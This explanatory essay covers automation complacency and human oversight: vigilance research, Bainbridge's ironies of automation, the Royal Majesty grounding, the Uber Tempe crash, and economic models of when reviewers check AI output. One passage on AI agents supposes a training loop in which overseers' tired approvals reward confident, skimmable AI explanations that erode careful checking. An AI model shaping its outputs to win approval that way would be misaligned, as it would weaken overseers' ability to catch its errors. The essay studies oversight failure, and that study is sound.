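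Unlike a missed failure, following wrong advice leaves it unclear whether the student didn't look at the gauge or looked and trusted the aid more. Limited attention explains not looking, but trusting the aid over the gauge is a mistake in weighing evidence. Skitka ran further studies to separate the two, making the gauge reading and the computer's advice equally prominent.

Skitka also tested whether a second crew member, training or a prompt to verify would help. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature and concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Reminding staff to "always double-check" after they miss errors is therefore unlikely to help much.

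### How the machine's success trains people to look away

Parasuraman and Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in one model. In it, three things influence how closely a person monitors a machine: the machine itself (how reliable and consistent it is), the person (for instance, their attitude to technology) and the situation (how much other work there is). These make the person more or less likely to let their attention shift away from the automated task. If it shifts, they sample less of the underlying information, or look at it without processing it.

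Most of the time, nothing bad happens when a person looks away from the machine, because the machine was right. Each uneventful hour makes it easier to look away for longer. Noticing a failure interrupts this process and makes the person watch the machine again, but they learn nothing from a failure they miss unless its consequences come back to them. A pilot who overlooks a failing engine will soon find out, but a reviewer who approves a letter wrongly refusing an insurance claim may never hear of the mistake, because the customer may assume the letter was right.

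The model therefore allows for the effects of experience and surroundings as well as a fixed limit. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), published ten years earlier, reproduced several of the main findings in a computer simulation using a connectionist network, a program made of simple linked units. The simulated operator monitored worse under automation, responded to changes in the automation's reliability as people do, and improved when it regularly took back control. The simulation included neither pressure from an employer nor a desire to avoid effort, so its results suggest that ordinary learning could produce complacency, though a program can imitate a pattern without working the way people do.

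Psychologists also disagree about why attention fades during a long watch. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that monitoring is so dull that people stop trying and respond mindlessly. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested that idea in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003) by measuring the mental workload and stress people reported during two kinds of vigilance task. They concluded that monitoring is hard work and that people's capacity for it runs down. If so, a reviewer who starts missing errors in the afternoon needs a rest more than a more interesting task or a reminder to be diligent. Mackworth's results with rest breaks also support this explanation. The workload and stress evidence is less direct than a count of missed signals because it relies on people's own ratings.

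### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before Parasuraman's first complacency experiment, Bainbridge argued that automation gives people the kind of work they do worst. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates the operator's job, then relies on the same operator to notice when the automation fails. Bainbridge called this an "irony", meaning circumstances that combine to produce the opposite of what one would expect.

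Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm must monitor it instead. But someone must then notice if the alarm stops working, and an operator will not watch an alarm that has been reliable for months. Another remedy is to make events more frequent, since people are better at noticing common signals. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it.

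An operator who checks everything may gain nothing from the machine. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer's decisions added to their work. An operator in that position can either do the job twice or rely on the machine.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a valve in a chemical plant begins to leak. The controller compensates by opening another valve a little further, and the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate. By the time the operator sees anything unusual, the process may be beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Operators miss the fault here because the machine's corrections remove the early signs of trouble, which differs from Doctorow's claim that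 AI mistakes look like correct work.

Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but by then their skill has faded. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might therefore need the most spending on training.

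Bainbridge based these arguments on industrial experience and earlier research, and ran no experiment to test them together. They concern skill as well as attention, since an operator who has never practised a skill will still lack it even if rest restores their alertness.

### Overseeing AI agents

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarised it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than a person can read them, so the person falls back on quick, habitual judgements and approves steps without working through them. Deskilling, they say, then makes quick approval even more likely.

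The user of an agent also has several jobs at once. Mitchell and colleagues list pursuing one's own goal, granting permissions, judging whether the agent's choices are accurate and safe, and foreseeing their possible consequences. People missed most failures under similar conditions in the 1993 experiment, where the joystick task took the place of the user's own goal. This similarity is a reason to expect complacency among users of agents, but it does not show how much there is.

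Studies of programmers provide more direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits are quicker than reading the code. Developers may adopt them because their attention flags, but a developer with good tests may also have sensibly decided that reading every line is not worth the time.

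The evidence for lasting mental decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues mention brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. But writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent, and reduced connectivity does not show that someone will miss an error. Studies of doctors who use diagnostic software bear more directly on whether people lose the skill to judge a machine.

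Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that did not exist in the industrial plants Bainbridge described. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. Tired overseers tend to approve explanations that read smoothly, so training on their approvals would favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make careful checking less likely. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and documents no case of it.

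Some people will object that users will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The aviation research gives them some support, since simple practice did not cure complacency there. But users might also adapt by learning which actions are dangerous and saving their attention for those.

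Another objection is that better explanations and records of the agent's reasoning will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but they say that reading an explanation takes attention, which is already in short supply. Explanations can also be wrong, and can lead people to trust the agent more when they should trust it less. The experiment by Duley and colleagues also suggests caution, because people missed failures on a display that was already in front of them.

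Mitchell and colleagues treat human limits as only part of the cause. They call fatigue physiologically inevitable, but they hold developers responsible for interfaces that don't account for it and employers responsible for targets that discourage scrutiny. Doctorow's position is similar in this respect, but he expects employers to resist the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues ask them to adopt.

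### When watching is the only task

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, which is an important limit on the attentional view. An earlier experiment shows how much complacency depends on this competition.

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Thackray and Touchstone expected to find complacency but did not. They asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to find any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had a computer aid that reported such pairs. The aid failed twice for each of these students, once in the first half-hour and once near the end.

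The 20 students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and the 20 without it caught 36. Everyone caught the earlier conflict, but the aid slowed people down at first. Students who had it took 28 seconds on average to notice that conflict, and the others took 14. By the end of the session the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With only two failures per student, the experiment could have missed a drop in detection of about 15 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to have missed a gap as large as the one between 82% and 33% in the 1993 study. The absence of a large effect therefore needs an explanation.

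Thackray and Touchstone suggested that instructions made the difference. They had told the students with the aid that acting as its backup was an important part of their job, and those students reported as much effort and attentiveness as the others. But the students in Skitka's experiment also knew that their aid might fail, and they missed many of its failures. They had a continuous joystick task, while the radar students had no competing task that took their attention off the aircraft. The radar students also had to look for aircraft whose altitude had disappeared from the screen, which gave them a reason to keep scanning the labels that would reveal a conflict.

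The radar experiment also counts against Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because 16 of the 20 students without the aid still caught the conflict near the end of the two hours. They did become more bored and tired, and they got slower and less reliable at finding conflicts, taking about 30 seconds on average in the second hour, up from 20 in the first. Students in both groups remained as quick as before at noticing a missing altitude, which they could see without comparing two aircraft.

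The aviation evidence therefore applies better to some reviewers of AI output than to others. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else is much like the people with the joystick and the gauges. An insurance reviewer whose only task is reading letters is closer to the radar students, who caught most of the failures. If that reviewer approves nearly everything unread, divided attention is a less likely cause than the number of letters, the effort of checking them or not knowing enough to judge them.

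## The view that organisations produce complacency

A manager decides that an insurance reviewer will handle 200 letters a day, and also sets the team's size, targets and training. Many safety scientists and sociologists look for the cause of missed errors in decisions like these. They accept that people have limited attention, but they think employers can plan for that limit. On this view, an employer that designs a job around vigilance nobody can sustain produces the complacency that follows.

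### From staffing levels to seconds per item

Managers influence checking first of all by deciding how much time reviewers have for it. Suppose *n* reviewers each work *T* minutes a day, spend a share *s* of that time reviewing, and split *N* items a day between them. Each item then gets an average of *a* = *nTs*/*N* minutes. If a proper check takes *r* minutes, and *r* is more than *a*, the reviewers can properly check at most a share *a*/*r* of the items. If a proper check reveals a share *d* of the errors, and nobody can tell in advance which items are suspect, the reviewers will on average catch at most a share *d* × *a*/*r* of all errors.

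Suppose the insurance reviewer also answers the telephone, which takes a quarter of the day. That leaves 360 minutes, enough for 60 six-minute checks, or 30% of the letters. If each check has a 90% chance of revealing an error, the reviewer catches about 27% of the errors. Training that made every check perfect would raise the figure only to 30%. A second reviewer with the same duties would raise it to 54%, but only the manager can hire one or give the telephone work to someone else.

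Targets can shorten review time further, for instance if the reviewer earns a bonus for clearing the day's letters by four o'clock. Liability has a less direct effect, by giving an employer that has to pay for wrong refusals a reason to hire the second reviewer. An employer lacks that reason if it can leave the cost with its customers, as Doctorow describes.

Some operators have only seconds to review a computer's decision. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training in the complex system. An incoming missile would leave little time under any management, but the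 operators did not decide that the system would act unless they objected, or how much training they would get. Cummings argues that accountability in such systems will most likely have to come from the policies of higher management.

Employers also decide how many tasks a worker handles at once. In Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, people missed most failures of an automated monitor with constant reliability only when they had two other tasks to do as well. A manager can create the same condition in an office by giving a reviewer other duties, such as answering the telephone. Because employers control workload, the finding supports the organisational view too, although it seems to favour human nature as the explanation. Workload is not the whole cause, since equally busy people caught most of the failures when the monitor's reliability varied.

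The calculation gives a ceiling on checking and no floor. A reviewer with half an hour for each letter could still approve it unread.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

An investigator who writes that an officer missed a warning out of complacency may have said only that the officer missed it. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Complacency was their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that feels like an explanation. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure. They also said that no observation could refute it and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They thought researchers should describe how people perform and guess less about their states of mind.

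*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015), a later article, makes the accusation about blame most clearly. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Dekker repeats a circular argument that the psychologist John Flach had pointed out: operators lose situation awareness because they are complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost situation awareness. He says that investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used both ideas to "explain" why an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, a crash that killed 49 people. He also describes a criminal trial in which the prosecution argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and had therefore been negligent. The charge is hard to answer because, after an accident, somebody can always find a fact that the operator did not know.

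Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the 2004 article in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own ratings, and can distinguish all three from performance. If so, claims about them can be tested and found false. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the profession, says that this reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique of situation awareness. The critics still disagree with the field's approach, and in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people as components of a work system.

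Complacency was not among the three ideas that Parasuraman and his colleagues set out to defend, so it needs its own defence. Laboratory experiments provide one, because their results can count against the idea. The prediction that people would monitor a steady machine less well than a changeable one was tested in 1993 and could have failed, and Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency in 1989 without finding it. An accident investigator has only one crew and one missed warning. Calling that crew "complacent" tells us something new only if there is separate evidence of how they usually monitored the machine, and some standard for how they should have done it. Dekker and Hollnagel are right that the word explains nothing when investigators have neither.

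### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Doctorow later borrowed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*).

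One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

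Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* had the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators did make the accident worse, as Elish accepts. But the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also directed workers to cut corners when testing valves and recording the tests, to save time and money. The presidential commission found systemic problems, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and called it a "normal accident", one that a system with so many tightly connected parts was bound to have sooner or later.

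Elish finds a similar arrangement in the certification of autopilots. Under US rules, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned, even if people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly.

Three Mile Island is weak evidence about complacency, because the operators overrode the machine rather than trusting it. Elish's idea concerns what happens after a failure, and she says it does not explain why responsibility goes missing in the first place. The operator does not always take the blame, either. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard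 about the overdoses.

Her argument does give a reason to distrust early accounts of accidents, and any count of accidents due to "human error" that relies on them. Jerome Lederer, a leading aviation investigator, had made a related complaint in 1974. He wanted investigators to replace "pilot error" with categories based on why the pilot erred, such as errors induced by the aircraft's design. Full investigations are a better test of the organisational view, because they take months and investigators have access to the equipment.

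### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that the cable of the ship's GPS antenna had separated at its connector. Within an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda, the receiver had lost the satellite signal and begun to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading. The estimate did not account for wind or current, which pushed the ship slowly westwards. The autopilot steered by this estimate for about 33 hours.

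The officers had several chances to notice the GPS error. A second receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land, showed the true position when the master checked it after the grounding. The second officer, who was on watch that evening, testified that he did not use it to verify the GPS. This gave the NTSB evidence of a habit as well as a missed warning. Lookouts told him about a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, and he acknowledged each report but did nothing. He had not seen a buoy marking the shipping lane, but he told the master he had because the GPS showed the ship on track. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours. At its normal setting, it should have sounded during the last hour before the grounding.

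The master telephoned or visited the bridge six times between 4.45 and 10 p.m. But on his visits he looked at the plotted positions and the radar map, both of which came from the faulty GPS data, and he otherwise relied on officers who trusted the same data. Similarly, an office that adds a second approver does not gain an independent check if both approvers consult the same source.

The design of the equipment made the fault hard to see. When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The receiver could have triggered a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot's designers had not expected a GPS receiver to send estimated positions, so the autopilot treated them as real. It compared the GPS position with its own estimate and would have sounded an alarm if the two had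 differed by more than 200 metres. However, neither estimate allowed for the drift, so they agreed while the ship went off course.

Majesty Cruise Line had set up the receiver to switch to estimated positions by default. It gave the second officer three weeks of on-the-job training, with no checklist or exam to test what he had learned about the bridge system. The manufacturer sold classroom and simulator training, but the company did not buy it and no international rule required it. The company told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not tell them how or require them to compare the two receivers. The manufacturer's manual had warned that if the system worked faultlessly, "it could happen that the navigator loses interest" in overseeing it.

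The NTSB divided the probable cause among the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It named weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors. So investigators can find that people relied too much on a machine without putting all the blame on them, though Dekker's examples might suggest otherwise.

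The case supports the organisational view, but not its point about seconds per item. The weather was calm, two lookouts were on duty, and the second officer had slept for seven hours and then napped for two. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and did not list time pressure among the causes. Comparing the two receivers would have taken about a minute. The company contributed through its training, procedures and equipment, but even if all three had been better, the officer might still have ignored three reports from his lookouts.

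### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact. In the days after the crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but would not rule out charges against the driver.

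According to Elish, the NTSB's preliminary report two months later showed that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own safety features whenever the software was driving, and those features would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver may have been looking at the touchscreen she had to monitor for her job, but there was also evidence that she was watching a programme on her phone.

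In its final report in November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also criticised Arizona's weak supervision of the tests. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

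The outcome in court fits Elish's description closely. The causes are less one-sided, because the driver chose to watch her phone, a second task that her employer had not imposed. The NTSB named her conduct alone as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors, whereas in 1997 it had included the cruise line and the design of the equipment in the probable cause along with the officers.

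But Uber had decided to rely on one person, watching a car that usually drove itself, as the only protection against a software failure, and it had little way of knowing whether she was watching. The NTSB used the word "complacency" to describe a hazard that Uber should have managed, rather than a fault in the driver's character, which avoids most of what Dekker dislikes about the word. Google, whose drivers presumably had the same limits of attention as Uber's, had already made a different choice. According to Elish, its self-driving car programme changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in an emergency.

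### When no employer is pressing

The main objection to the organisational view is that people stop checking even when no employer is pressing them. The students in Skitka's experiment had no quota and no job to lose, and they still followed a machine's wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. A freelance programmer at home can click "allow" without reading the command. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had a quiet evening and plenty of time. If complacency appears with and without pressure from an employer, that pressure does not seem to be its cause.

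The best reply concedes that organisations don't create the limit on people's attention, but holds that they decide how much depends on it. A laboratory has no employer, but someone still assigns the tasks. Skitka's students had to manage a joystick as well as watch the gauges. Thackray and Touchstone's students, who monitored a radar display, had no such distraction and were clearly told to act as backup to their automated aid, and they caught most of its failures. Even when a programmer works at home, a company has chosen how often the assistant asks for permission and whether it asks about harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. People's attention is much the same in all these settings, but the number of failures they miss varies a great deal with how the work is set up.

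This reply is persuasive about remedies, since an employer can change a rota but not human attention. As an account of causes, it risks being unfalsifiable, because if every feature of a person's surroundings counts as organisational, no missed error could count against it. Dekker and Hollnagel found the same fault with the concept of complacency. To avoid this, supporters of the view have to say in advance which arrangements would be good enough. They might say, for example, that reviewers will check what they approve if they have enough time, one task, proper training and the authority to refuse. Conditions on the Royal Majesty met part of that standard, with two receivers, a quiet watch and two alert lookouts, and the second officer still did not compare the receivers' positions. His training fell short, so the grounding does not refute the view, but it does count against any version that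 relies on time alone.

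## The view that checking less is often sensible

Checking takes time, and most checks of a good machine find nothing wrong. Some engineers and economists therefore think that a person who skips checks may be using their time sensibly. If they are right, a missed error need not mean that the reviewer's attention failed or that an employer demanded too much, because any policy of checking only some things will let a few errors through.

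### How often should an operator look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument to complacency researchers in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so checking one gauge means not watching the others. Moray and Inagaki argued that operators are complacent only if they check the machine less often than an optimal observer would. A missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency, because an optimal observer would miss some too.

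Engineers already had one way to estimate how often an operator should check an instrument. John Senders, who studied how people monitor instruments, borrowed a theorem from signal processing: to follow a signal that fluctuates up to *W* times a minute, an observer must sample it at least 2*W* times a minute. A gauge that rises and falls no faster than once a minute therefore needs a look every 30 seconds. That schedule covers the gauge's normal movement, but an operator who follows it perfectly will still miss about two-thirds of faults that last only ten seconds. As Moray objected, Parasuraman's 1993 experiment did not compare people with an optimal observer.

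*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later supplied a standard of this kind for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Its results, based on earlier researchers' data, are mixed. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, although the optimal strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This is consistent with complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

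Defenders of the attentional view can reply that people sometimes look at a display without noticing what it shows. People missed failures even when Duley and colleagues put the gauges directly in their line of sight, so an operator can check on the optimal schedule and still miss a failure. Moray and Inagaki's standard can justify looking seldom, but it does not explain why someone who looked failed to notice.

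Their standard also depends on how much harm a missed failure does, and to whom. A laboratory volunteer loses nothing by missing an engine malfunction, so a volunteer who acted optimally in their own interest alone might never look at the gauges.

### When a check is worth its cost

For a reviewer who approves documents one at a time, the question is simpler. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

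where *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss that catching it would avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking.

In the insurance office example, checking a letter takes six minutes, which costs $3 if the reviewer's time costs $30 an hour. One letter in 100 contains an error, and a check catches half of these errors because the others involve points of law the reviewer doesn't know. An error costs the firm $400 in complaints and rework. The expected benefit of a check is 1% × 50% × $400, or $2. This is less than the $3 cost, so the firm does better to send the letters unread.

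Suppose the reviewer, the software and the letter stay the same, but a wrong refusal also costs the customer $1,600. The total loss is then $2,000 and the expected benefit of a check is $10, so skipping the check is a mistake.

Sometimes a person can redo the work instead of checking it. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a rational person will still accept the AI's answer if its chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus λ/(γ + β), where λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns $6, a wrong one loses $4 and thinking costs $1, the person gains by accepting advice they know to be up to ten percentage points less accurate than their own judgement.

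### Whose loss counts

People who apply the same rule can reach different answers because each counts only their own losses. In the insurance office, checking all 200 letters costs the firm $600 a day and catches one error on average. Catching that error saves the firm $400, so the firm loses $200 a day by checking. But it saves the firm and its customers $2,000 combined, a net gain of $1,400. A firm that ignores its customers' losses will correctly calculate that checking is against its own interests, and will stop.

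The reviewer may have less reason to check than the firm does. Suppose managers trace one error in ten back to the person who approved it, and that person loses a $100 bonus. An error then costs the reviewer $10 on average, and a check is worth five cents to them. Few people would do six minutes of tedious work for five cents if nobody could tell whether they had done it.

This connects the economic view to Doctorow's point about Air Canada's chatbot. It shows that the public can lose even when the reviewer and the firm both act rationally and nobody in the chain is lazy, overworked or deceived.

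Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop the point for a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on the AI's work unchecked, or pass it on after checking. In their main example, success is worth 8 points to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure costs them 6 and 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Consider a worker who cannot spot the AI's errors and for whom the task takes 3 points' worth of effort:

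| Expected value | Task done by hand | AI's work passed on unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| To the worker | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| To the institution | 6.6 | 4.9 |

In the model built by Huang and his co-authors, the worker gains by handing the task to a less accurate machine and the institution loses, even though the worker is unbiased and has no mistaken beliefs about the AI. Behaviour also changes abruptly, because a worker's best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Two people who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors may therefore work in completely different ways, and a manager who watches for a gradual decline in checking might not see one before checking stops.

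### What happens as the AI improves

A better AI lowers *p*, which makes each check less valuable. With the figures above, the firm checks only if more than 1.5% of letters are wrong. If it counted its customers' losses, it would keep checking until the error rate fell to 0.3%.

| AI's error rate | Does the firm check? | Wrong letters sent, per 1,000 | Worth checking if customers' losses count? |
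|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 1.6% | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| 1.4% | No | 14 | Yes |
| 1.0% | No | 10 | Yes |
| 0.2% | No | 2 | No |

When the AI's error rate falls from 1.6% to 1.4%, the firm stops checking, so the number of wrong letters that reach customers rises from 8 to 14 per 1,000. Customers are better off than before only once the error rate falls below 0.8%, and even then nobody is looking for the errors that remain.

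The sudden rise occurs because the firm in this example can only check fully or not at all. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the reviewer chooses how long to spend checking. The model sets the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes at 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error, so the first few minutes of a check are the most productive. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it is not caught, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

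Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the error rate and minimises total time lets errors through at the same rate however good the AI is. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about four if it is wrong 2% of the time, but 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases. A better AI reduces that share only once it is good enough for the reviewer to stop checking altogether, whereas quicker checks reduce it straight away. The exact result depends on Lijo's formula for finding errors, and he reports that the rate of missed errors drifts when he uses other formulas.

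Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes expensive for the same reason. Suppose the insurer pays a bonus for each correct letter. A check raises the chance that a letter is correct by only *p* × *d*, so a reviewer who values the effort of a check at $3 will gain from checking only if the bonus exceeds $600 a letter when 1% of letters are wrong, or $6,000 when 0.1% are. The insurer would also pay the bonus on nearly every letter, since nearly all are correct without checking.

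*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends a result by Bastani and Cachon and proves that this problem is general. For simple bonuses, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. It may grow more slowly under more elaborate schemes, but under any scheme that depends only on the accuracy of the final work, it grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. A $600 fine for each wrong letter would give the reviewer the same incentive at little cost to the insurer, but few people would accept such a job.

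Yin and his co-authors suggest planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If 5% of letters contained a planted error and a check caught half of them, a bonus of just over $120 per catch would make checking worthwhile for reviewers. This would cost the insurer about $3 a letter on average, however rarely the AI itself made mistakes. Reviewers must be unable to tell letters with planted errors from real ones, or they will check only the planted ones.

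AI can also change who agrees to review. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, where researchers can decline a review, do it properly, or accept it and let an AI do most of the work. Once the AI is good enough, less conscientious researchers who used to decline begin to accept. Journal editors would then find reviewers more easily, but the average effort per review would fall.

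### Recruiters with better and worse AI

These models depend on assumptions about how people behave, and a few researchers have tested whether effort really falls as AI improves. In the best-known experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and choose candidates for interview on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which choices were correct.

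Some recruiters had no AI, while others had recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or always. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and recruiters could confirm it in eight practice rounds with feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua recorded how long they spent on each application and how often they clicked to reveal more of it.

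Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, clicked more, and were less likely to follow the recommendation. They also made better assessments on average, but the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is better, and weaker evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

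Popular accounts have exaggerated Dell'Acqua's finding. Both imperfect AIs improved recruiters' performance on average, and recruiters with the perfect AI did best. But Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins 2024), says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's results give employers reason to worry about how recruiters use a good AI, but no reason to make them work without AI.

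Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a model much like the checking rule. A recruiter can find out the truth about a candidate with an effort of *C*, and does so only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's output, is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter investigates when that probability is between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter investigates less. The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which would make recruiters with a useless AI perfectly accurate. The recruiters who had no AI did worst, so the assumption is far from true of them, and Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is a simplification.

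More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. But with the perfect AI, they did worse than novices because they were more willing to overrule it. A reviewer who checked only when it was worthwhile would have followed the perfect AI every time, so these recruiters were checking too much.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found the same fault in a paid online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua would expect, but the loss was too small to outweigh the value of the information. The larger problem was that people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much rather than because they distrusted the AI. When the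 AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

The best arrangement for this task was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. The AI in the experiment was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and his co-authors estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of cases but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. For simple true-or-false questions, approving the AI's answer unread may now reduce accuracy very little. However, the calculation gives every error the same weight, so it doesn't cover cases where one kind of error is ruinous.

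The evidence on bonuses is less favourable to the economic view. If reviewers simply weigh effort against reward, money should matter a great deal. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with a bonus for accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance. Among raters with AI assistance, the bonus did not significantly raise accuracy or reduce reliance on the AI when it was wrong. The bonus may have been too small to justify the extra effort, or the raters may already have been doing their best, in which case they needed better evidence or more knowledge.

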